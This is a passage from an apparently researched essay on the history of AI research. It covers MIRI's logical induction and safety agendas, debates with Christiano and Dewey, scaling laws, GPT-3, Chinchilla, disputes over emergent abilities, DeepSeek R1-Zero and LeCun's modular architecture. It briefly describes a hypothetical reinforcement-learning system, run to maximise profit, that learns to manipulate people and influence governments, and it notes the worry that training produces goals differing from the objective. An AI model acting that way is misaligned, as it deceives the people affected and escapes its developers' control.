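- **Vingean reflection.** How can a program trust a smarter successor whose choices it can't predict?

Soares and Fallenstein accepted that people might build general intelligence without answering any of this. They thought doing so would be dangerous, so they chose problems whose solutions would help with safety in particular. A reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines existed. They expected safety and capability to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

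### Putting a price on unproved mathematics

MIRI made the most progress on logical uncertainty. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π could reasonably give a 10% probability that it is a 7, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real machine can't meet this standard. Whenever it predicts what software will do, it faces the same difficulty as the person who hasn't calculated the digit.

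In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day a slow theorem prover adds to its list of proved statements, and traders buy and sell shares at that day's prices. The traders are computer programs whose running time on day n may grow like n² or n³, for example, but not exponentially.

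A trader's holdings have one value for each way of calling statements true or false that is consistent with what the theorem prover has listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A market that no efficient trader can exploit is a "logical inductor".

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof arrived on day 10, the trader would never have risked more than $5, and from then on would make a guaranteed profit of 50 cents a day. The price therefore has to rise.

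Traders can also profit from statements they don't understand. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in statement A at 20 cents each and ten in statement B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If the theorem prover shows that at least one statement is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can produce such prices, using this procedure:

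1. List all the efficient traders, and on day n use the first n of them.
2. Run each trader with a budget of $1, again with $2, and so on, scaling down any trade that could lose more than the budget.
3. Combine them into one firm, in which trader k with budget b has a weight of 1/2^(k+b). The most the firm can lose is the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all traders and budgets, which is $2.
4. Set the day's prices so that the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. The permitted gain shrinks each day, which keeps the total below a fixed limit.

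If any trader could exploit these prices, it could do so with some finite budget. The firm holds a fixed fraction of that trader's shares and can lose at most $2 on everything else, so the firm's gains would be unlimited too. The fourth step rules this out, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

The fourth step also requires traders to respond gradually to prices. The statement "The price of this statement is below 50 cents today" shows why. At 49 cents it is true and worth $1, so traders should buy, but at 50 cents it is false and worthless, so they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling, the market could not settle at any price. A trader whose orders change smoothly must pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the market can settle there.

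### How far this was from a machine

Garrabrant and colleagues derived many good properties from this one condition. If no efficient program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. The market can also price theorems correctly before the theorem prover proves them. Suppose a simple program writes out a series of theorems, and the first takes a day to prove, the second 10 days and the third 100 days. The market eventually learns the pattern and prices each new theorem near $1 as soon as the program produces it.

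This solved a problem that mathematicians and philosophers had discussed since at least 1950, but nobody could use the solution to build anything. Garrabrant and colleagues called the running time "abysmal", and they proved that no program can calculate how long to wait before a theorem's price gets close to $1. Such a program could be used to determine whether any given statement has a proof, which is known to be impossible. There is also no way to make a logical inductor prioritize a particular question.

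It also has no goals and takes no actions. Garrabrant and colleagues left open a further problem that arises in choosing an action. To compare its options, an agent has to ask what would happen if its own program produced a different output from the one it will produce. In 1993 a mathematician could say something sensible about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the theorem was proved in 1994, anything would follow under strict logic, including 1 = 2. An agent that knows its own program needs answers more like the mathematician's when it considers outputs it will not produce.

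MIRI's *New paper* (2016) called the result "a major breakthrough". Soares later gave a more modest reason for his excitement: somebody had written down a theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical statements, which nobody could do a few years earlier.

### The case for assuming known methods

In the same announcement, MIRI said it would spend about half of its research time on a second agenda, in case advanced AI came soon and descended directly from current machine learning. One of the agenda's eight problems was how to train a system to leave unusual cases out of a concept, so that, for example, a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty would assume that the cat isn't food.

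In November 2016 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, argued that this possibility should be the largest focus of the whole field. He called AGI built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence "prosaic AGI". His argument went roughly like this:

1. The chance of prosaic AGI is more than 10%. Learning algorithms with a lot of data and computation had already done surprisingly well compared with methods that require people to understand how to think.
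2. If it comes, it may come soon. He guessed that an hour of safety research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years.
3. People can work on it now, because they already know roughly what such a system would look like. Having the finished system might make them several times faster, but it wouldn't supply the missing ideas.
4. Even if AGI needs new ideas, it will probably use many of the same techniques, so much of the work will still apply.

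Christiano didn't think prosaic AGI would be safe by default. He imagined a reinforcement learning system running a company to maximise its profit. The system might learn to manipulate people and influence governments as well as to make cheaper products. Developers could reward a system for something easy to calculate, such as profit, but had no way to make it do what people actually wanted.

Some people at MIRI thought that nobody could make such a system safe. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because someone may always find one that nobody has considered. If the problem was hopeless, he wanted strong evidence of that as early as possible, since AI researchers would probably need it before they agreed to change course or coordinate. This is a good reply, because the research would be useful whichever side was right, but it assumes that people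 would recognise failure. A method that seems to work on weak systems could still fail on strong ones.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, reviewed MIRI's agenda. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write the case for it. The version he found most convincing was that developers who lack a satisfying description of good reasoning will make many design mistakes. Even small mistakes in an advanced AI could be catastrophic, according to this argument, and people may be unable to intervene afterwards. Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's theories would prevent them.

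Dewey estimated a 20% chance that this research, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other safety research. He had two main reasons for doubt. First, he knew of nobody who had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to explain or fix a fault in a working AI system. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, had existed since 2000 without helping in this way, although two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired them. Second, few AI researchers supported the work. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed MIRI papers for Open Philanthropy. Some admired individual results, but the reviews were unfavourable overall.

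The second reason is weaker, as Dewey partly recognised. He thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up.

He lowered his estimate to about 10% because he thought another approach was probably more promising, in which developers could train a system on human examples and feedback until it reasoned in ways that people approve of. A very harmful decision would then require a series of steps that people endorse. This approach suited the language models that people went on to build. His safety argument is weaker where reinforcement learning rewards only a correct final answer, because then nobody has approved the steps that led to it.

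Soares replied that some early design decisions are hard to undo. In the 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this choice still causes security holes. Storing the length would have needed no new theory, though, so Soares's other example, probability theory, was a better example of why theory matters. Machine learning researchers use probability theory to justify and improve their methods, and he expected a theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way.

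He also corrected Dewey's account of the danger. He thought a seriously flawed design would most likely fail to work, or be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. He saw the danger as their possibly having no idea how to fix it.

Dewey still wanted Open Philanthropy to fund some of this research, because hardly anyone else would and he respected the people doing it. He thought MIRI was about the right size. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020.

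### The rocket analogy

In 2018 MIRI published *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that was its fullest answer to the complaint that its work had nothing to do with real AI. The dialogue is set in a world that has aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, fears that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't arrive there. Alfonso thinks pilots can steer as they go.

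Beth's institute studies how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody plans to travel by cannon. Beth answers that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. The cannonball problem represents MIRI's work on agents that build trustworthy successors. Another of Beth's projects, adding up ever smaller vectors (an early form of calculus), represents logical uncertainty.

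The dialogue explains well why a theorist might study something as unrealistic as a market for mathematical statements, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect such work to succeed. Its readers know that calculus and Newton's laws could be discovered, whereas nobody knew whether an equally useful theory of intelligence existed. Beth herself admits that it is hard to tell in advance which questions will prove important.

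A critic of the rocket analogy pointed out that people needed the same theory to reach the Moon at all as to reach it safely, whereas they might build a very powerful AI without the theory needed to make it safe. MIRI agreed, and was in a hurry for that reason. An earlier essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, had already distinguished the knowledge needed to get off the planet from the knowledge needed to reach a chosen destination.

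### A replacement for gradient descent

By then MIRI had begun a more practical programme. Nate Soares (2018), its executive director, said it grew out of separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself. The most ambitious aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Optimization here means any search for something that scores well on an objective. MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent that was as widely applicable, but whose products people could understand and direct from the start.

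Soares thought that a system built on the principles of 2018 would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made it much more robust. He compared training to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who use birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce a machine with goals different from the objective it was trained on. He accepted that gradient descent might well reach AGI without anyone understanding how.

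The programme also aimed to make parts of thinking transparent without going back to symbolic AI, and to test alignment problems in software. MIRI's programmers wrote much of the code in Haskell, which suits precise mathematical descriptions of what each part of a program does. The new method didn't have to match machine learning in speed, cost or ease of use. Soares called the work "blue sky" research and said the method would not be classifying images any time soon.

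How the method was supposed to work is not public, because MIRI had decided to keep most new results secret unless there was a specific reason to release them. Soares was unsure whether a theory of safe optimization would also help people build dangerous AI. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error in a calculation without speeding it up, or probability theory, which became central to machine learning. Researchers also said they thought more freely when they didn't have to consider the risks of publishing each idea.

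Soares expected the secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less outside criticism, hiring would be harder and donors would be less able to judge the work. Even so, the institute grew. It budgeted $2.1 million for 2017. In 2018 it spent just over $3.75 million and reported progress that was "steady and significant" but much slower than it wanted. In 2020 it spent slightly more than $7.4 million. These totals also cover other research, recruitment, offices and moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic, so the new programme cost less.

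### The end of the programme

In December 2020 MIRI (2020) published a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He couldn't say whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory behind it was wrong. Slow progress was part of the reason for stopping. Soares believed that safety researchers were working to a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly was not worth continuing even if it might eventually succeed. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work.

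The three possible causes have different consequences for the designed route. If the team carried out a good idea badly, someone else could try again. If the problem was too difficult, a larger group might still solve it, though perhaps not before somebody trained a network to AGI level. If the theory was wrong, other designs might not share its faults. Outsiders have seen neither the theory nor the software, so they can't tell which of these happened or learn much from the mistakes.

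MIRI had one small team working for about three years, a much less thorough trial than Cyc's four decades. The team was also looking for a way to make AI understandable and never got as far as trying to build a general intelligence, so its failure is weak evidence about whether anyone could design one.

MIRI's experience is stronger evidence about whether the insight Yudkowsky had asked for in 2008 could come soon enough. In 2018 Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI would resolve enough of its confusion in time. By 2020, with more money and staff, the approach's strongest believers had concluded that they were moving too slowly.

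MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other safety proposals, and didn't conclude that Christiano and Dewey had been right about the alternatives. They later began campaigning for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

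## Scaling laws and unplanned abilities, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, MIRI gave up its search for a replacement for gradient descent. The same year, OpenAI published evidence that language models trained with ordinary gradient descent would keep improving as they grew, along with a formula for how much. The formula predicts a model's average error but not what the model will be able to do, and researchers have argued ever since about whether those abilities can be predicted.

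### How error falls as models grow

The error, usually called the loss, measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. When a model had plenty of data, its loss closely followed this formula:

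L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, not counting those that turn tokens into numbers. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.19 for one with 3 billion. Similar formulas hold for data and computation. The exponent for computation is only 0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. The team knew the formulas had to fail eventually, because they would take the loss to zero and nobody can predict text perfectly.

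Kaplan and colleagues found that changing a network's shape while holding its number of parameters fixed altered the loss by only a few percent, which bears directly on how much of a mind people need to design. The loss of a network with 6 very wide layers was within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. They mainly compared transformers with other transformers, however, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of design. They likened their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules, and hoped somebody would find the underlying theory.

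### What GPT-3 could do from a few examples

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether it could learn a task from its prompt. They typically gave it 10 to 100 worked examples, followed by a new case to complete. Its weights did not change, so anything it learned from the examples lasted only while they were in the prompt.

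GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit additions right only about half the time. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in their test and found 17, though they may have missed some because they searched for only two ways of writing each sum. But GPT-3 also made mistakes such as not carrying a 1, which suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling memorized answers.

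When its prompt included examples, GPT-3 recovered 67% of words that had punctuation inserted between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", compared with 8% without examples. It scored 65% on multiple-choice analogies from old SAT college entrance exams, where the average applicant had scored 57%. People trying to tell its short news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Given an invented verb, "to screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, it wrote a sentence about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went out to eat ice cream.

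It also failed at some simple tasks. It could almost never read a word spelled backwards, perhaps because it receives text in chunks of several letters. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

OpenAI had expected some of this. Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to test whether learning from examples would improve with model size, as the loss did. But nobody wrote a procedure for addition or unscrambling words, and the model was still trained to predict the next token.

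### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave the clearest statement of what these results might mean in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Gwern had expected the gains from size to fade before a model reached 100 billion parameters, and was surprised when they didn't. The strong version of the hypothesis is that once people have an architecture that works at any size, they can get more sophisticated behaviour simply by training ever larger networks on ever more varied data. Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which large networks are necessary but researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one. This is close to what Clune called the manual path.

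The argument for the strong version goes roughly as follows:

1. What people write depends on logic, causes, motives and facts about the world.
2. A model can lower its loss cheaply at first, by learning which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words go together.
3. Once it has learned these, most of its remaining errors are in passages that are hard to predict without knowledge or reasoning.
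4. To lower the loss further, it has to learn whatever gets those passages right.
5. A model that predicted text as well as people do would therefore have to understand what they write about.

Gwern gave rough numbers for these steps. An untrained model needs 8 bits of information to specify each character. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces reduces this to about 5, and between 1 and 2 the model's text starts to sound human for a few sentences at a time. People need about 0.7. Always choosing "she" correctly for someone called Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", saves less than 0.02 bits per character. So a model can become much better at following a story while its average error hardly falls.

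Gwern also had to explain why a network would learn to add instead of memorising sums. His answer was that memorising is easier at first, and a small network with little data may never get beyond it. But the Internet contains far too many sums to store. With enough data, a general method for adding takes up less of the network than a list of answers and gives better predictions.

Gwern had long found this argument logically sound but unconvincing. A perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but learning to be one might take more text than exists, or the model might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Some programs are provably intelligent in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it had improved in line with the scaling curves and had also learned to learn from examples. Gwern did not know what a model with a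 still lower loss would learn, and knew of nobody else who did.

Others expected much less from the same results. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at writing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it". Later models have proved new mathematical theorems, so the forecast was badly wrong about reasoning. But by then their developers had added a good deal of reinforcement learning to text prediction, so these proofs don't show that text prediction alone would have been enough.

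### Smaller models and more text

The first scaling laws were wrong about how to divide computation between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times as much computation make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built ever larger models but still trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. They thought Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly by using the same learning-rate schedule for every length of training, and partly by relying on much smaller models. They fitted this formula to their results:

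L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, since even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what someone will write next. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

To test the formula, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. N^0.34 is then about 4,870, so the second term is 406.4 ÷ 4,870, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the third term is 0.163. The table compares Chinchilla with models the size of GPT-3 and of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about as much computation.

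| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| GPT-3's size | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.03, but its additional training text lowers it by 0.09. Chinchilla also did better in practice, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

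The constants themselves turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 of DeepMind's training runs by reading the positions and colours of dots on a published chart. They found that the original constants fitted these runs badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. One of the original team's lead authors confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit is:

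L = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

This gives about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.01 for a model of GPT-3's size. Chinchilla is still ahead, but by about half as much, and the new fit agrees with DeepMind's advice of 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports this advice. Developers now often use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

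The scaling laws predict a model's error well but are much less useful for predicting its abilities. The table gives nearly the same loss for GPT-3's size as for Gopher's, but GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, 16 points below Gopher. Some of the difference may arise because the formula describes models trained on DeepMind's text and has no term for what the text contains. Forecasters did not predict ability much better. In 2021, 73 of them predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla exceeded the second figure in March 2022.

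Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth loss curve might hide large changes in what a model can do. They compared this to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which inventions are behind it.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues listed dozens of abilities that appeared in large models but not in smaller ones. They concluded that nobody could predict these emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the ability. Some techniques also worked only on large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step began to help at around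 100 billion parameters.

The most telling case is a test on words with two meanings, which GPT-3 had failed. Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same one-directional design as GPT-3 but 540 billion parameters, which showed that a larger model could overcome the limitation without a redesign.

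Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
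|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The first column rises gently and the second shoots up, although they describe the same models. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors in a real answer aren't independent, but they found the same pattern in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The jump became a steady improvement when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they set many more problems, even the small models got a few completely right.

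They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of Wei and colleagues' examples. Over 92% of the abilities labelled emergent there depended on one of two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, as in the arithmetic example, and the other is multiple choice, where a model scores 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If a model's probability for the correct option rises from 0.30 to 0.34 while a rival option stays at 0.32, its score jumps from 0 to 1. On several tests where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump, the jump disappeared when the researchers based the score directly on the probabilities.

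Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They checked six of their tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models that still scored close to chance. But they pointed out that this improvement can't be used to predict the model size at which the score will rise sharply.

Other researchers have found jumps that don't depend on how answers are scored. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU stays flat until a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain level and then climbs, even on smooth measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small networks that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. When tested on adding numbers longer than those in training, the networks fell into two clusters, again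 on a smooth measure. A steady rise in average performance could therefore come partly from a growing share of networks making the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported cases but not all.

The smooth measures can also be less relevant in practice, because someone who wants a program usually needs all of it to work, and a nearly correct one may be no use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may be choosing their smooth measures only after they have seen an ability appear on the natural measure.

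Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a sudden jump in a score need not mean a sudden change in the model, and that people who treated every jump as a mystery were too hasty. But their argument is only about whether abilities arrive suddenly and unpredictably. Nobody designed these abilities, and an engineer who could predict when a model would learn to add would still not have written the procedure it uses.

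### Forecasting test scores

Since then researchers have tried to forecast abilities directly. They usually predict a model's loss from the computation used to train it, then predict its test scores from the loss. The second step is much less reliable because scores on different tests follow different patterns. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) found that some rise steadily with scale, others level off and some even get worse, so no single type of curve fits them all. Its solution was a second neural network, trained to forecast a model's scores from its scores so far and its loss on individual tokens. Over 66 tests the forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. The drawback is that people can't read the network as they would a formula.

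*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training often brings out abilities a model already had but did not show, so models trained with similar amounts of computation can get very different scores.

These methods also need a test whose scores they can forecast. If nobody has thought of an ability, nobody has measured it in smaller models, so there is no curve to extend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that one of the best ways to discover new abilities is to release a model and see how people use it. This is sensible for an ability like writing poetry, but dangerous if the model turns out to be able to help someone make a weapon.

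### Reasoning trained on purpose

From 2024 the laboratories relied less on new abilities appearing by themselves and began to train reasoning directly with reinforcement learning, first in OpenAI's o1 and then in models such as DeepSeek-R1. Automatic checks of the answers determined the rewards, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason the method became central. The basic reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

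DeepSeek's most informative experiment was R1-Zero. The company took its base model, which had learned only to predict text, and went straight to reinforcement learning without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The training method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another:

1. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is 0.43.
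2. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.7, and a wrong one gets about −0.6.
3. Gradient descent makes every token in the attempts with positive scores more likely, and every token in the others less likely.

This procedure doesn't specify what good reasoning looks like. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The score reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of many answers to each question. R1-Zero's answers also grew longer as training went on, and it began going back over its work, often after writing something like "wait". DeepSeek's researchers called one such passage an "aha moment" for both the model and themselves.

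DeepSeek planned for R1-Zero to get better at mathematics and chose problems with checkable answers. It told the model to write out its reasoning before the answer and rewarded it for keeping to that format. It did not tell the model to check its work or to try another approach when stuck. The model also developed habits that were unplanned and unwelcome. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mostly English and Chinese. To correct this, DeepSeek started again with thousands of examples written in a more natural style and added a reward for keeping to one language.

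It is harder to say how new the abilities were, because the base model had presumably read many worked solutions, including some in which people notice a mistake and start again. Outsiders can't settle the question by examining the reinforcement learning data either. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that DeepSeek has not said where the problems in that data came from.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out the two sides of the dispute. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. The training method supports this view, because if all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training can therefore only build on solutions the model sometimes finds by itself. A low score can also greatly understate a model's ability. A model that solves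 a problem on 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in twenty attempts. Raising its success rate to 70% makes it far more useful without necessarily teaching it anything new.

The other group points to models that, after training, solve problems the base model fails however many times it tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* takes this side and proposes that training on problems a model can already solve makes it more reliable at individual steps, which lets it combine them into longer solutions it could not complete before. The arithmetic is the same as in the dispute over emergence. If each step of a forty-step solution succeeds with probability 0.8, the model completes it about once in 7,500 attempts, compared with about once in eight at 0.95.

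This explanation suggests that the two sides are closer than they sound. The model could already do the individual steps, but in practice it could not produce the long solution. Whether the result counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. R1-Zero is a weaker example of an unplanned ability than GPT-3's addition, because its developers were trying to improve its mathematics, although nobody planned the way it would solve the problems.

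### The trend up to late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 the group reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which was five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later.

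Marcus had objected that scaling laws only measure how well a model predicts words. A rising index of test scores partly meets this objection, because many of the tests require a model to solve problems. But the index is weaker evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis than Kaplan's curves, which compared models trained by much the same method at different sizes. The models at the top of the index also differ in their data, their reinforcement learning and the time they spend on each answer. The index therefore shows that training as a whole is still producing more capable models, but it does not separate the effect of size from that of better methods.

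## Rival architectures and the results of scaled models, 2022 to 2026

While language models' test scores rose, several well-known researchers kept arguing that these models would never reach general intelligence, however large they grew. They wanted people to design more of a mind's overall plan or find something better to train, though few wanted to go back to writing down knowledge by hand. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the most detailed plan.

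### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he doesn't expect language models to do it. He explained why in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. A language model learns to predict every detail of its data. This works for text, because a model can give a probability to each of a finite number of words, but nobody can list the possible next frames of a video. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. LeCun also thinks that a language model can't plan by predicting the results of possible actions and searching for the best ones. He says a system that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid" when people ask questions that developers didn't train it on, and that people will ask such questions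 however many the training covers.

LeCun often compares the data a child takes in with the data used to train a large model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in his talks he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large model. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued at a conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, and children born blind also grow up intelligent. LeCun answers that the repetition in vision allows a network to find structure.

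Some of his other arguments have failed. In talks from 2023 he reasoned that if each token has a probability e of introducing a mistake, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.01, only 0.7% of 500-token answers would be right. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If it corrects nine in ten, e falls to 0.001 and 61% of the answers are right. Reasoning models go back over their work and now write correct proofs far longer than 500 tokens.

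LeCun also told Lex Fridman in January 2022 that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. About a year later, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations.

### The six parts of his plan

LeCun (2022) described his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that lists "cognitive architecture" among its keywords. The machine has six modules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that each is assumed to be differentiable, which means that error signals can pass back through it and gradient descent can train the modules together. Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup from the kitchen:

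- Perception turns the camera images into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts the state that would follow from each action the robot might take.
- The cost module gives each predicted state a single number, its "energy", which measures the robot's discomfort. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) explain that one part, the intrinsic cost, can't be changed, while another, the critic, learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later on.
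- Short-term memory stores the current and predicted states along with their costs.
- The actor proposes a sequence of actions, adjusts it until the predicted cost is as low as possible, carries out the beginning and plans again.
- The configurator adjusts the other five for the task, for example by making perception look for cups and ignore the wallpaper. VentureBeat calls it the key to making one architecture handle many tasks.

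Planning every movement this way would be slow, so LeCun wants the actor to learn to imitate its own successful plans until it can act without planning. Soar's chunking did something similar with rules.

LeCun's plan lies between the designed and trained routes. People would design the division into modules and the intrinsic cost, and training would supply nearly everything else, including all the robot's knowledge of kitchens. The least developed part of the plan is the configurator. LeCun left open how it would learn to break a complicated task into smaller ones. Minsky's proposal for combining symbols with networks also left open how the part in charge would work.

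### Predicting representations instead of pixels

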